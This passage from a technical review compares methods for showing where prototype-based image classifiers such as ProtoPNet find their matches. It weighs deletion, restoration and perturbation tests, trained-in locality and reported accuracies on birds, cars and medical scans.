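Wolf and colleagues report a far larger gap than Xu-Darme and colleagues do. For each prototype, they took the training image it came from, where the squared distance to the prototype is zero by construction, and set the highest-ranked pixels to zero one at a time. Their score becomes more negative as the distance grows, so a lower score indicates a better ranking.

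| Images | Network | Enlargement | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNeXt50 | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | ResNeXt50 | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | ConvNet | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

ProtoPFaith beat enlargement by a factor of more than 1,000 in all eight combinations of network and dataset, but the size of that factor is a poor measure of how much better the explanations are.

One reason is that the score uses distances, which can differ much more than the similarities computed from them. Squared distances of 0.001 and 1 differ a thousandfold, but the corresponding ProtoPNet similarities, 6.8 and 0.7, differ only tenfold. The printed formula also adds up the changes over classes, prototypes and steps, then divides by the sum of these three counts instead of their product, so the scores aren't averages.

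The test also suits Shapley values, which measure what happens when a baseline value replaces a pixel. The test replaces pixels with zeros, so a method that calculates nearly the same thing should do well on it. That isn't unfair, since many readers want to know the effect of removing pixels, but it makes the test less independent than it looks.

The tiny scores on the X-rays are harder to interpret. ProtoPNet's heatmaps mostly marked the background there. The background of an X-ray is usually close to black, and Wolf and colleagues scaled these images so that black is near zero. Setting a black pixel to zero leaves it almost unchanged, so the scores would be tiny whether the network ignored a black background or relied on it. The bird and dog results avoid this problem, since those photographs rarely have large black areas.

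The scores cover each prototype only on the training image it came from, so they don't show whether ProtoPFaith is also better at locating a match in a new photograph, which is what a user usually sees.

### Restoring pixels to an image of noise

Gautam and colleagues ran their test in the opposite direction, starting with an image of random noise and restoring a photograph's pixels in order of importance while tracking the similarity score. A good ranking should restore the score quickly. Averaged over 50 stop-sign images, PRP restored it faster than enlargement, with and without the yellow square. PRP also restored the class score faster. Two of the ten prototypes already had a high similarity to pure noise, so the test could measure little for them.

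Carmichael and colleagues ran the same test on their own prototype networks. They reported the area under the similarity curve, where 1 corresponds roughly to immediate recovery, and the percentage of pixels needed to reach the original score. They could apply PRP to only two networks because its code supports only the ResNet family.

| Network | Mean receptive field | Measure | Enlargement | PRP | Receptive-field mapping |
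|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.4% of the image | Area | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 15.4% of the image | Pixels needed | 96.8% | 25.4% | 4.1% |
| ResNet50 | 69.8% of the image | Area | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 69.8% of the image | Pixels needed | 97.8% | 100% | 72.8% |

PRP performs better than enlargement on ResNet18 but worse on ResNet50. Receptive-field mapping performs best on both, and it also outperforms enlargement on the eight other networks in the paper.

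The two measures can lead to very different judgments of the same method. On ResNet18, enlargement needs 96.8 percent of the pixels to recover the full score, but its area of 0.88 means that most of the similarity returns much earlier. Full recovery is a strict standard because one influential pixel near the end of the ranking can delay it.

Receptive-field mapping has a built-in advantage on the second measure. Once every pixel in a cell's receptive field is restored, the cell must return to its original value, whatever the rest of the image contains. A map that restores the right field first therefore needs few pixels when the field is small. On ResNet50, where the field covers about 70 percent of the image, the method needed 72.8 percent of the pixels, which is hardly better than restoring the field in any order.

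### Why the results conflict

The four groups of researchers asked similar questions but ran quite different tests.

| Researchers | Networks | Change to the image | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu-Darme and colleagues | ProtoPNet and ProtoTree | Blacked out up to 2% of pixels | Similarity of the original best cell |
| Gautam and colleagues | ProtoPNet with ResNet34 | Restored pixels to noise | Similarity score and class score |
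| Wolf and colleagues | ProtoPNet without the logarithm and with limited latent values | Set top pixels to zero | Squared distance |
| Carmichael and colleagues | Shortened networks with cosine distance | Restored pixels to noise | Similarity score |

The results conflict most sharply for PRP on ResNet50. PRP beats enlargement in the tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues but loses to it in those by Carmichael and colleagues. This could be because the tests cover different ranges of pixels. The deletion test stops at 2 percent, so it measures how well a method finds the 1,000 most critical pixels, but not how it ranks the other 49,000. The area in the restoration test depends on the whole ranking. PRP could be better than enlargement at ranking the most critical pixels and worse at ranking the rest.

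Scattered selections may also help in the deletion test and hurt in the restoration test. Deleting scattered pixels breaks up edges and textures over a wide area. Restored scattered pixels are surrounded by noise and form no recognizable texture, whereas a compact disc restores an intact piece of the photograph. This would favour PRP in deletion and enlargement in restoration, but it can't be the whole explanation, since PRP won the restoration test on ResNet18.

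The networks also differed. Xu-Darme and colleagues took features from the end of ResNet50, as ProtoPNet normally does, while Carmichael and colleagues took them from an earlier layer to keep receptive fields smaller. Carmichael and colleagues also replaced the squared distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. PRP's rule for dividing a score within a cell uses squared differences, so it may suit their networks less well.

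Wolf and colleagues also changed the network, but their changes probably didn't put enlargement at much of a disadvantage. Removing the logarithm alters the contrast of a similarity map but keeps its cells in the same order. More importantly, their explanations are of a modified ProtoPNet, so the same scores may not apply to an ordinary trained one.

All these tests also give the network images unlike those it was trained on. Noise with a few fragments of a bird probably differs more from the training images than a photograph with 1,000 black pixels does. The synthetic-bird benchmark trains its networks on altered images, but none of the photograph studies did.

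The deletion results of Xu-Darme and colleagues are probably the most relevant for someone using a standard ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, because they tested those networks with little modification and included a random baseline. The results support replacing enlargement with PRP, especially for ProtoTree. The evidence doesn't show that PRP is the best method in general, because SmoothGrad did slightly better on VGG19, and Wolf and colleagues compared ProtoPFaith only with enlargement.

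### Heatmaps, boxes and current practice

Most of these tests evaluate heatmaps, and none deletes the contents of a bounding box. The usual box contains the top 2 percent of an enlarged map but is always larger, sometimes many times larger. For ProtoTree, deleting the core of the marked region had almost no effect, which is evidence against a box drawn around it, but the rest of the box could still contain pixels that mattered. A direct test would black out the whole box and compare the effect with that of blacking out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere.

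Better heatmaps won't necessarily produce better boxes. Xu-Darme and colleagues crop their patches to the top 2 percent of pixels as ranked by PRP or SmoothGrad. If those pixels are in separate places, as with the yellow square and the letters on the stop sign, a rectangle around them will again include everything in between.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) cite the criticism by Xu-Darme and colleagues and use PRP instead of enlargement to visualize the prototypes of all three networks they evaluate. Using one method makes the networks easier to compare. But any measure that depends on where a prototype appears in the image then evaluates the network and PRP together, so the result may not apply to the boxes and heatmaps that ProtoPNet's own code draws.

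## Changing the image and watching the similarity score

Deletion tests damage the pixels that an explanation ranks highest. The opposite test leaves the marked region alone and changes the rest of the image. If the region contained everything the network used to find the match, the similarity score would stay the same.

### Altering only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this idea into a benchmark. For each test photograph, their program takes the prototype with the highest similarity score and draws its bounding box. It then keeps the pixels inside the box fixed and searches for the change to the pixels outside it, up to a set strength, that lowers the score the most.

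The box here encloses the top 10 percent of the heatmap's pixels instead of the usual 5 percent, which makes it 80 pixels wide rather than 57 around a single round peak. The larger box leaves fewer pixels outside it to alter, so the usual box would probably do somewhat worse.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Location change | One minus the overlap of the old and new boxes (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together) |
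| Activation change | Drop in the prototype's similarity score, as a share of the original score |
| Rank change | Increase in the number of prototypes of other species that score higher than this one |
| Accuracy change | Drop in the network's accuracy, in percentage points |

All four values would be zero if the network depended only on pixels inside the box. Sacha and colleagues tested four networks with ResNet34 backbones on the bird dataset and averaged the results of three training runs for each.

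| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

The similarity score of ProtoPNet's best match fell by almost a quarter on average, although nothing inside the bounding box had changed. On the car photographs, it fell by 28.4 percent.

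The location change is harder to picture. An 80-pixel box that moves sideways by 11 pixels, a third of a cell, has a location change of 24 percent. But the average would also be 24 percent if the box jumped to a completely different place in about a quarter of the photographs and stayed put in the rest. To tell a moving match from a box that merely stretches towards a second peak, one can use the separate measures of Schlinge and colleagues, which track the displayed region, the highest value in the similarity map, and the map's whole pattern. (They also renamed the metrics, so "prototype activation change" has different meanings in the two papers.)

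### How much a worst-case change reveals

A drop in the score proves that the network used pixels outside the box in that photograph, but it doesn't measure how much the network relies on such pixels in ordinary photographs, because the program looks for the most harmful change it can find.

Suppose that changing any one of the 43,776 pixels outside an 80-pixel box by a fixed amount moves the score by one tiny unit, up or down. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 209 units, the square root of the number of pixels. If every change pushes the score down, it falls by 43,776 units. That is about 200 times the typical change, so many negligible influences can add up to a large change in activation.

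The changes may also be fairly strong. Sacha and colleagues set a limit of 0.4. If this applies to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel can change by up to 102 of the 255 brightness levels.

The metrics also don't show which pixels outside the box mattered. In one of the paper's illustrations, the match depends on background in the upper left, far from the box. In other images, the influence could come from feathers just outside it, which would be a much smaller fault. By the bell-curve calculation for VGG19 described earlier, an 80-pixel box would contain about 64 percent of the influence on its central cell, and much of the rest would come from pixels close to the box.

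This may be why ProtoPNet looks so much worse on the benchmark than on the synthetic birds, where removing a background object almost never lowered the class score by 5 percent. The two results are compatible, because a network can be highly sensitive to carefully chosen changes in the surroundings and still make little use of the surroundings normally. But the two tests also used different networks and images. A fairer comparison would replace the backgrounds of real photographs with other real backgrounds.

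A low activation change is weaker evidence than a high one. Sacha and colleagues define misalignment by the largest effect that any change outside the region could have, but their search covers only changes below the limit and may miss the one with the largest effect. A value near zero therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the surroundings.

By activation change, TesNet looks seven times as robust as ProtoPNet, but some of that gap probably comes from the similarity formulas. TesNet projects a cell's vector onto the prototype's vector, and for vectors of length 1 the result equals one minus half the squared distance between them. If the squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.03, ProtoPNet's similarity drops by 23 percent, from 4.6 to 3.5, while the projection drops by only 1 percent, from 0.995 to 0.985. When Sacha and colleagues trained TesNet without its special training terms,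 it stayed just as robust, so they also concluded that the similarity function was mainly responsible. They count this as a strength of TesNet, though it may partly reflect the different scales of the two similarity scores.

The rank and accuracy changes have a different problem because the altered pixels can lie inside the boxes of other prototypes. Both metrics are therefore also affected by damage to evidence that those boxes mark correctly. With a VGG16 backbone, TesNet's activation change was only 1.0 percent, but its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 72.6 percent. Such a small drop in one prototype's score can hardly explain the loss of accuracy, so altering the pixels probably disturbed many other prototypes.

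VGG16 also reduced ProtoPNet's activation change, from 23.7 to 7.0 percent. Sacha and colleagues think the reason is VGG16's narrower receptive field, which would fit the theory. Li and colleagues cite the benchmark as a reason to distrust enlarged maps, but they suspect the pooling steps that shrink the grid inside the backbone.

### Training the network to ignore the surroundings

Sacha and colleagues also propose two changes to training that make the network itself more local. They call this misalignment compensation.

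The alignment loss requires two passes through the network. After the first pass, the program picks a random prototype of the correct species, keeps the 10 percent of image pixels with the highest values in its heatmap and blacks out the rest. The second pass produces a new similarity map from the masked image, and the loss penalizes the difference between the two maps. A weight, which Sacha and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 10, sets the penalty's strength.

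Masking augmentation is simpler. In half of the training images, it covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, so the network can't always rely on the whole bird being visible.

The table gives the results for ProtoPNet, with the alignment loss at its highest weight. (For the loss alone, the accuracy before the change is the sum of the reported accuracy after it and the reported drop.)

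| Images | Training | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Birds | Alignment loss | 18.3% | 2.9% | 73.3% | 66.5% |
| Birds | Masking | 16.7% | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Birds | Both | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Cars | Standard | 35.3% | 28.4% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| Cars | Alignment loss | 21.8% | 1.7% | 88.7% | 78.5% |
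| Cars | Masking | 35.2% | 28.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| Cars | Both | 12.5% | 1.3% | 88.0% | 86.4% |

On birds, the alignment loss alone lowered accuracy by about three points, but adding masking offset the drop. Masking alone gave most of the improvement in activation change and raised accuracy by about two points, so someone who cares about both measures might reasonably leave out the loss. On cars, masking alone had no effect. The loss alone kept the best prototype's score nearly constant, but accuracy still fell by 10 points on the altered images, and only combining the loss with masking protected the predictions.

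Results varied among the other networks. TesNet did best with masking alone, which reduced its activation change to 0.1 percent and raised its accuracy from 81.6 to 82.6 percent. ProtoPool barely improved, and its location change fell only from 31.8 to 30.0 percent. When the loss had a weight of 1, ProtoTree's activation change fell from 6.5 to 1.7 percent and its accuracy did not drop, but at a weight of 10 its accuracy fell from 82.5 to 72.4 percent. Calculating the loss lengthened training by 40 percent on average.

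The training blacks out or covers parts of the image, whereas the benchmark searches for harmful changes, so these gains aren't simply the result of training on the changes used in the test. But they apply only to newly trained networks and don't improve the boxes of an existing ProtoPNet.

### Faint noise and JPEG compression

The benchmark concerns where a match came from, but an earlier critique questioned what a match means. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that prototypes explain a decision only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on ProtoPNet.

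In the "Head on Stomach" experiment, researchers added noise to correctly classified photographs. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head that had matched the head in the photograph now matched the stomach, with an even higher score, though the network still named the right species. In a sample of 200 photographs, the researchers could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5 percent of cases with ResNet18 and 93.0 percent with ResNet34.

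Both the box and the heatmap moved to the stomach along with the match. Unlike Sacha and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues put the noise in the patches concerned, so both displays may have correctly shown which pixels produced the new match. The explanation became implausible, but not necessarily unfaithful. The experiment undermines the reader's further inference that patches close in latent space also look alike to people.

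Hoffmann and colleagues concede that neural networks were already well known to be vulnerable to crafted noise. They tried the standard defence, adversarial training, in which the network trains on images containing such noise. This reduced the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent.

The compression experiment is more worrying in practice because nobody has to attack the network. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of only 100 of the 200 bird species. A similar difference between classes could arise whenever their images come from different sources, such as two hospitals with different scanners.

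| Backbone | Accuracy, test images compressed in the same way | Accuracy, original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had evidently learned to use the compression traces, which narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. When the researchers showed the network an uncompressed version of a photograph, the score of its best prototype dropped sharply and the order of the strongest prototypes changed, although the two versions look almost the same to people.

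No box or heatmap could have revealed this cue, because the traces cover the entire photograph. Even if a mark on the bird's head were in the right place, a reader would still assume that the match was based on the head's colour or shape.

In this case, the remedy was easy to apply. When Hoffmann and colleagues randomly compressed half of all training images, regardless of species, the similarity scores became much more stable, though not completely stable. Accuracy on original photographs stayed within two points of that of ordinary ProtoPNets.

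### What a prototype responds to

A survey of prototype networks, *This looks like what?* (2025), also notes in general terms that a similarity score doesn't show whether colour or shape was important. It mentions that a vision-language model could describe the match in words, but the description wouldn't necessarily reflect what the classifier did.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, Nauta and colleagues approached the problem by experiment. They made five altered versions of each bird photograph and ran each through a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet121 backbone:

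- a shift in hue, so that a blue bird becomes purple
- lower saturation
- lower contrast
- a wavy distortion that changes shapes
- a smoothing filter that removes texture but keeps outlines

The importance of a characteristic for one photograph is the original similarity minus the similarity after the change, both measured at the same cell. If a match scores 5 on the original and 3 after the hue shift, hue has an importance of 2. To keep the comparison fair, Nauta and colleagues tuned the five changes so that each moved the latent vectors by the same average distance.

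They also calculated an overall importance for each prototype by averaging over all training images, giving more weight to images in which the prototype is clearly present. Suppose a hue shift lowers a score of 6 by 2 in one photograph and leaves a score of 1 unchanged in another. The plain average of the two drops is 1, while the average weighted by the original scores is (2 × 6 + 0 × 1) / 7, or about 1.7. Without the weights, photographs that lack the part would make every characteristic seem unimportant.

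Saturation and contrast had only moderate effects. The effects of shape, texture and especially hue varied widely between prototypes, from small to large. In several cases the results contradicted what a person would guess from the marked patch. One prototype showed red webbed feet, which people would probably take to represent webbing. But hue mattered far more than shape, and the closest matches among other species had red feet without webbing. Another prototype showed a red eye, but its closest matches had dark eyes with light and dark stripes around them.

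The white pelican is the clearest example of how the location of a match doesn't show which features matched. Four of its prototypes look nearly the same to a person, but for one photograph, the first depended mostly on shape and contrast, the second and fourth on hue, and the third on texture. Even perfectly accurate boxes or heatmaps could be almost identical for all four. A heatmap doesn't show these differences any better than a box does, because its colours show only how strong the match is at each place.

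The method has its own limitations. Nauta and colleagues altered whole photographs, so a drop in similarity after a hue shift doesn't prove that the hue inside the marked patch caused it. If the receptive field is large, the background colour could have contributed. Smoothing away texture can also soften shapes, as Nauta and colleagues acknowledge, and the method treats the characteristics as separate.

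One of their checks is also unconvincing. They report that the overall importances don't differ significantly between training and test images, but cite very small p-values, which would normally indicate a difference. The scores may still be stable, because with 2,000 prototypes even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The matches with red feet and striped eyes are better evidence.

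### Bird species explained by car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) created an extreme gap between latent and visible similarity. They replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, with parts of car photographs, and the altered networks still recognized birds.

| Backbone | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
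|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

In one explanation, the main reason for classifying a bird as a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. In others, blue birds matched blue cars.

Baniecki and Biecek's conclusion that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" seems too strong. The car parts were the closest available substitutes in latent space, and further training adjusted the network to them, so the new prototypes could work much as the old ones did. The experiment does show that good accuracy is no evidence that the pictures attached to the prototypes mean anything to people. It also shows how easily people can find reasons for a match. An eye and a headlight are both round and shiny, so a reader who saw only small patches might accept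 the comparison.

Their other experiment is more relevant to the choice between boxes and heatmaps. They made versions of PIP-Net that changed their diagnosis of skin lesions or bone X-rays when a small patch was added to a corner of the image. The most successful network with a disguised explanation changed its diagnosis for 91.0 percent of skin images with the patch, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 percent. The success rate across the six disguised networks ranged from 75 to 91 percent.

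Baniecki and Biecek first displayed the explanations as boxes. In several examples, none of the boxes marked the planted patch, although it had caused the change in diagnosis. They also displayed heatmaps, because Opłatek and colleagues had argued that similarity maps are more faithful than boxes, but the patch could remain hidden in those as well. In other versions, the explanation made the false diagnosis look well supported. The attempt to hide the patch sometimes failed, and the explanation then marked it as important.

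These networks were trained to mislead, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary networks do so. But they show that replacing boxes with heatmaps doesn't protect against tampering. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand doesn't either, because the images that illustrate them don't contain the patch. A method that traces the decision back to the pixels might do better. Baniecki and Biecek note that post hoc explanations could expose such an attack, as relevance propagation did with the yellow squares on stop signs.

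## Networks built so that the marked region is the evidence used

Researchers can change a network so that the marked region accurately shows the evidence used, instead of looking for a better way to mark the region in an existing network. Sacha and colleagues' training methods make a network less sensitive to pixels outside the marked region, but they can't rule out that such pixels matter. A limit built into the architecture can rule this out, because if a cell's receptive field covers only part of the photograph, pixels outside that part can't affect the cell, whatever the weights are.

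Suppose a network with such a limit takes the largest value of each similarity map as the similarity score, and the software marks the winning cell's entire receptive field. Changes outside the marked region can't lower the score, because the winning cell keeps its similarity. They can still raise it by creating a better match elsewhere. They can also change the predicted species by affecting the scores of other prototypes.

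### PixPNet and the size of the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues limited the receptive field in PixPNet (pixel-grounded prototypical part network) by cutting standard backbones off at an intermediate layer. To choose the cut-off points, they trained many shortened networks on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and plotted accuracy against mean receptive field. They looked for a "Goldilocks" zone, where receptive fields are small enough to isolate an object part but large enough for accurate classification.

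They also simplified the last step of the classification by scoring each species as the sum of its ten similarity scores, with no learned weights. By their count, this reduces the explanation of one class score from 4,000 numbers (2,000 similarity scores and 2,000 weights) to 10.

The table shows their results on bird photographs, which they did not crop.

| Backbone | Cut-off | Mean receptive field | Accuracy |
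|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Fourth pooling layer | 9.7% of the image | 75.3% |
| VGG16 | Fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG19 | Fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG13 | Fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16 | Fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | Fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | Third group of layers | 100% | 81.8% |

Accuracy falls by 6.4 percentage points from the largest field to the smallest. Within each VGG network, the earlier cut-off lowers accuracy by about 3 points. Some of that loss may come from having fewer layers rather than from the smaller field, since the cut changes both. Accuracy also depends on the backbone. A shortened ResNet18 with a mean field of 15.4 percent reached 57.2 percent accuracy, 19 points below the VGG16 with a field of nearly the same size.

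The averages understate how much of the photograph central cells can depend on in the networks in the middle of the table. In the VGG16 with a mean field of 52.5 percent, the layer sizes give each cell a field 212 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide photograph. As with VGG19, cells near the edges lower the average. The central cell can depend on 90 percent of the photograph and a corner cell on 30 percent. Birds are usually near the middle, so the cells that match them probably have larger fields than average.

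By contrast, the VGG13 with the smallest field in the table has cells with fields at most 76 pixels wide, about a third of the photograph's width. A field that size could isolate a head or a wing in a close-up, but it could contain the whole bird in an uncropped photograph taken from a distance.

The ResNeXt variant doesn't fit the claim that PixPNet localizes object parts. Its mean receptive field is 100 percent of the image, and by Carmichael and colleagues' own argument, a cell with such a field represents the entire image. Yet in their main comparison, they credit all four PixPNet variants they list with localizing to parts. They deny this to ProtoPNet, TesNet and others with the same mean receptive field.

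"Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks" reports that PixPNet outperforms ProtoPNet, which it lists at 80.2 percent accuracy, but only the variant with the 100 percent receptive field does. The comparison somewhat disadvantages PixPNet, because the ProtoPNet figure comes from cropped photographs. The paper also reports that ProtoPNet's code used accuracy on the test images to guide training, whereas PixPNet's training used separate validation images. Even so, PixPNet offers either good localization at 75 to 77 percent accuracy or 82 percent accuracy with no localization.

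The VGG13 with the smallest receptive field in the table is more consistent than ProtoPNet but less stable. Consistency is the share of prototypes that land on the same annotated bird part in at least 80 percent of the relevant images. The VGG13 scores 66.9 percent and ProtoPNet 24.9 percent. With ordinary enlargement of the similarity map, the same VGG13 scores 48.1 percent, so both the network and the way the region is drawn seem to contribute. Stability measures how often a prototype keeps the same parts after noise is added to the photograph. On this measure, the VGG13 scores 45.0 percent and ProtoPNet 58.9 percent.

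The consistency measure also uses a fixed square, 72 pixels wide, whatever the network. This is close to the VGG13's real field of 76 pixels. For the ResNeXt variant it leaves out most of the pixels a cell can depend on, so a good score there would say little about where the evidence came from. (The paper also lists identical consistency and stability scores for the ResNeXt and for another network with a field of 69.9 percent, so one pair may be a copying error.)

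### Small patches in retinal scans

Proto-BagNet, which Djoumessi and colleagues designed to detect drusen in retinal scans, limits the receptive field much more. Each cell depends on a square 33 pixels wide, which covers 0.4 percent of a scan 496 pixels wide. They report a receptive field of 427 pixels for an ordinary ResNet-50.

One such square rarely contains all the evidence, because drusen can appear in several places. The network therefore averages the five highest similarities of each prototype. It has five prototypes for healthy scans and five for scans with drusen, so at most 50 squares determine a diagnosis. Even if none overlapped, they would cover only 22 percent of the scan.

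Djoumessi and colleagues trained and validated the network on 34,962 scans and tested it on 498 others, 248 of them with drusen.

| Network | Accuracy | Drusen scans detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| BagNet without prototypes | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 94.0% |

Djoumessi and colleagues describe Proto-BagNet's performance as comparable to that of the other networks. But their percentages imply that it missed about 15 scans with drusen while ProtoPNet missed one, a difference that would probably matter to a clinic. BagNet without prototypes missed about six, so the small patches alone don't explain Proto-BagNet's misses. They acknowledge that some of their additions trade off against accuracy, including a penalty that keeps similarity maps sparse and another that keeps prototypes different from one another.

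To test faithfulness, the network was run again on the test scans with everything masked except the five best squares of each prototype. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the outputs separate diseased from healthy scans, differed by only 0.0002 between the original and masked scans. The average output stayed at 0.03 for healthy scans and 0.96 for diseased ones.

The architecture nearly guarantees this result. If the selected squares are intact, their similarities stay the same, and no prototype's average can fall. The output can change only if the masked area, or an edge between a mask and a square, produces a better match. The test shows that this rarely matters, but the receptive field itself is a stronger reason to trust the squares.

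They also masked the squares to test their importance. When they masked the squares in diseased scans that matched disease prototypes, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average. When they masked the squares in healthy scans that matched healthy prototypes, it rose by 0.27.

An ophthalmologist also marked the drusen in 40 test scans. On average, 84 percent of the squares selected by disease prototypes contained marked drusen. The network used the remaining squares too, so they are not necessarily drawing errors. They may show that the network relies on something other than drusen, or that the ophthalmologist missed some drusen.

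Drusen suit this design because they are smaller than 63 micrometres and fit inside a square of 33 pixels. Djoumessi and colleagues note that other clinical tasks may need a different receptive field. A disease that changes the overall shape of the retina, for example, would be hard to recognize from squares this small.

### Cropping before the network runs

Limiting the receptive field usually means giving up depth. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) keeps a full ResNet-50 and limits its input instead. A segmentation model first divides the photograph into regions. ProtoMask then crops a rectangle around each region, enlarges the crop and passes it through the network separately. Each crop produces a single vector, so ProtoMask compares prototypes with crops rather than with cells of a latent grid. The similarity score comes from the best-matching crop.

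For each crop, the network receives only the pixels inside the rectangle, so pixels outside it can't affect that crop's vector, however large the receptive field is. ProtoPNet's bounding box doesn't limit the network's input in this way.

This guarantee applies only once the crops exist. The segmentation model processes the whole photograph, so a change in the sky could alter the outline of the bird's head and thus the crop. The rectangular crop also includes whatever lies between the outline and the crop's corners, such as a branch behind the tail. Inside the crop, Meinert and colleagues still use prototypical relevance propagation to show which pixels mattered. Its errors are confined to the crop but can still mislead a reader about which pixels mattered there.

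The experiments used two segmentation models, SAM2, which supplied 11 crops per bird photograph, and SLIT, which supplied 8. The table compares both with a ProtoPNet trained in the same framework. Location contrast measures how far apart the marked areas of different prototypes are, and it is higher when the areas overlap less.

| Network | Accuracy | Part consistency | Share of the bird covered | Location contrast |
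|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | 73.0% | 6.1% | 42.6% | 21.6 |
| ProtoMask with SLIT | 60.1% | 6.0% | 42.6% | 16.9 |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 68.6% | 47.1% | 10.1% | 55.0 |
| ProtoPNet, whole photographs | 63.5% | 63.9% | 21.6% | 53.0 |

With SAM2, ProtoMask is more accurate than both ProtoPNets, but all these figures are low because the researchers didn't tune the training for each network. ProtoPNet usually reaches 76 to 80 percent on birds. On cars, however, ProtoMask scores 80.8 percent, slightly below the 81.9 percent of ProtoPNet trained on cropped cars.

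The results for parts are much worse. Only about 6 percent of ProtoMask's prototypes match the same bird part consistently, and their marked areas cover a large share of the bird and overlap heavily. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation. When they tuned the two models on a small set of birds, fewer than 9 percent of the regions recurred with the same meaning across images of a species. The whole bird is easier to find repeatedly than its beak, so the network seems to have ended up using large crops. In those cases the rectangle does enclose the evidence, but the reader learns little more than that the network used the bird.

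### Making channels compete for locations

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, take a different approach. Their network leaves the receptive field alone and discourages prototypes from claiming the same place. OPAL's prototypes are fixed output channels, five for each species, rather than copies of cells from training images. The network classifies a bird photograph as follows:

1. An ordinary convolutional backbone computes the latent grid.
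2. A further layer converts each cell's vector into 1,000 numbers, one for each channel.
3. At each cell, a softmax function turns the 1,000 numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. For each channel, the network keeps the largest share in the grid and records the cell where it occurred.
5. The species whose five channels have the largest total wins. (The published rule normalizes the 1,000 maxima and measures distances to fixed points, but it picks the same species.)

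The softmax makes channels compete for each cell, so two channels can't both have a high share of the same cell. If only two channels are active at a cell, with values of 5 and 3, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If the second value also rises to 5, each share becomes 0.5.

Carretero and colleagues write that one location therefore cannot support several prototypes. This is slightly too strong, because two channels with moderate shares could still peak at the same cell, though they rarely do. They measured collapse on a scale from 0, where a species' five channels all peak in different cells, to 100, where all five peak in the same one. On birds, the average was 1.7 with the softmax and 77.3 without it. An average of 77.3 means that the five channels shared about two cells.

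On cropped bird images, OPAL with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone reached 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 84.2 percent for the same backbone with an ordinary classifier and 79.2 percent for ProtoPNet.

But competition determines which channel gets a cell, not which pixels affect the cell. To display a channel's evidence, the software maps the cell to a patch of the photograph using the same positional rule as ProtoPNet. Carretero and colleagues call this patch "the exact evidence" for the channel's contribution. That description fits the cell, where the channel's maximum occurred, but not the patch, because nothing limits the cell's receptive field to it.

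They also tested OPAL with ResNet-50 on photographs 224 pixels wide. Djoumessi and colleagues report a receptive field 427 pixels wide for ResNet-50, so even a corner cell can depend on nearly every pixel in the photograph. ConvNeXt-Tiny's receptive field, calculated from its layer sizes, is about 1,700 pixels wide.

Carretero and colleagues say in their conclusion that the locality of convolutional networks naturally grounds the evidence in the image. Locality makes it reasonable to expect patches to be roughly right, but OPAL's design does not guarantee this, so it remains an assumption about what training produces. None of their reported experiments tests the assumption by keeping a patch fixed and changing the pixels around it.

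### Proving a prediction without pixels

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) explain a prediction with a list of facts about the latent grid instead of a picture, which could be false. They call this list an abductive latent explanation. The facts are enough to fix the prediction, so any image for which they hold must receive the same class.

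Their example is a network with five prototypes that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

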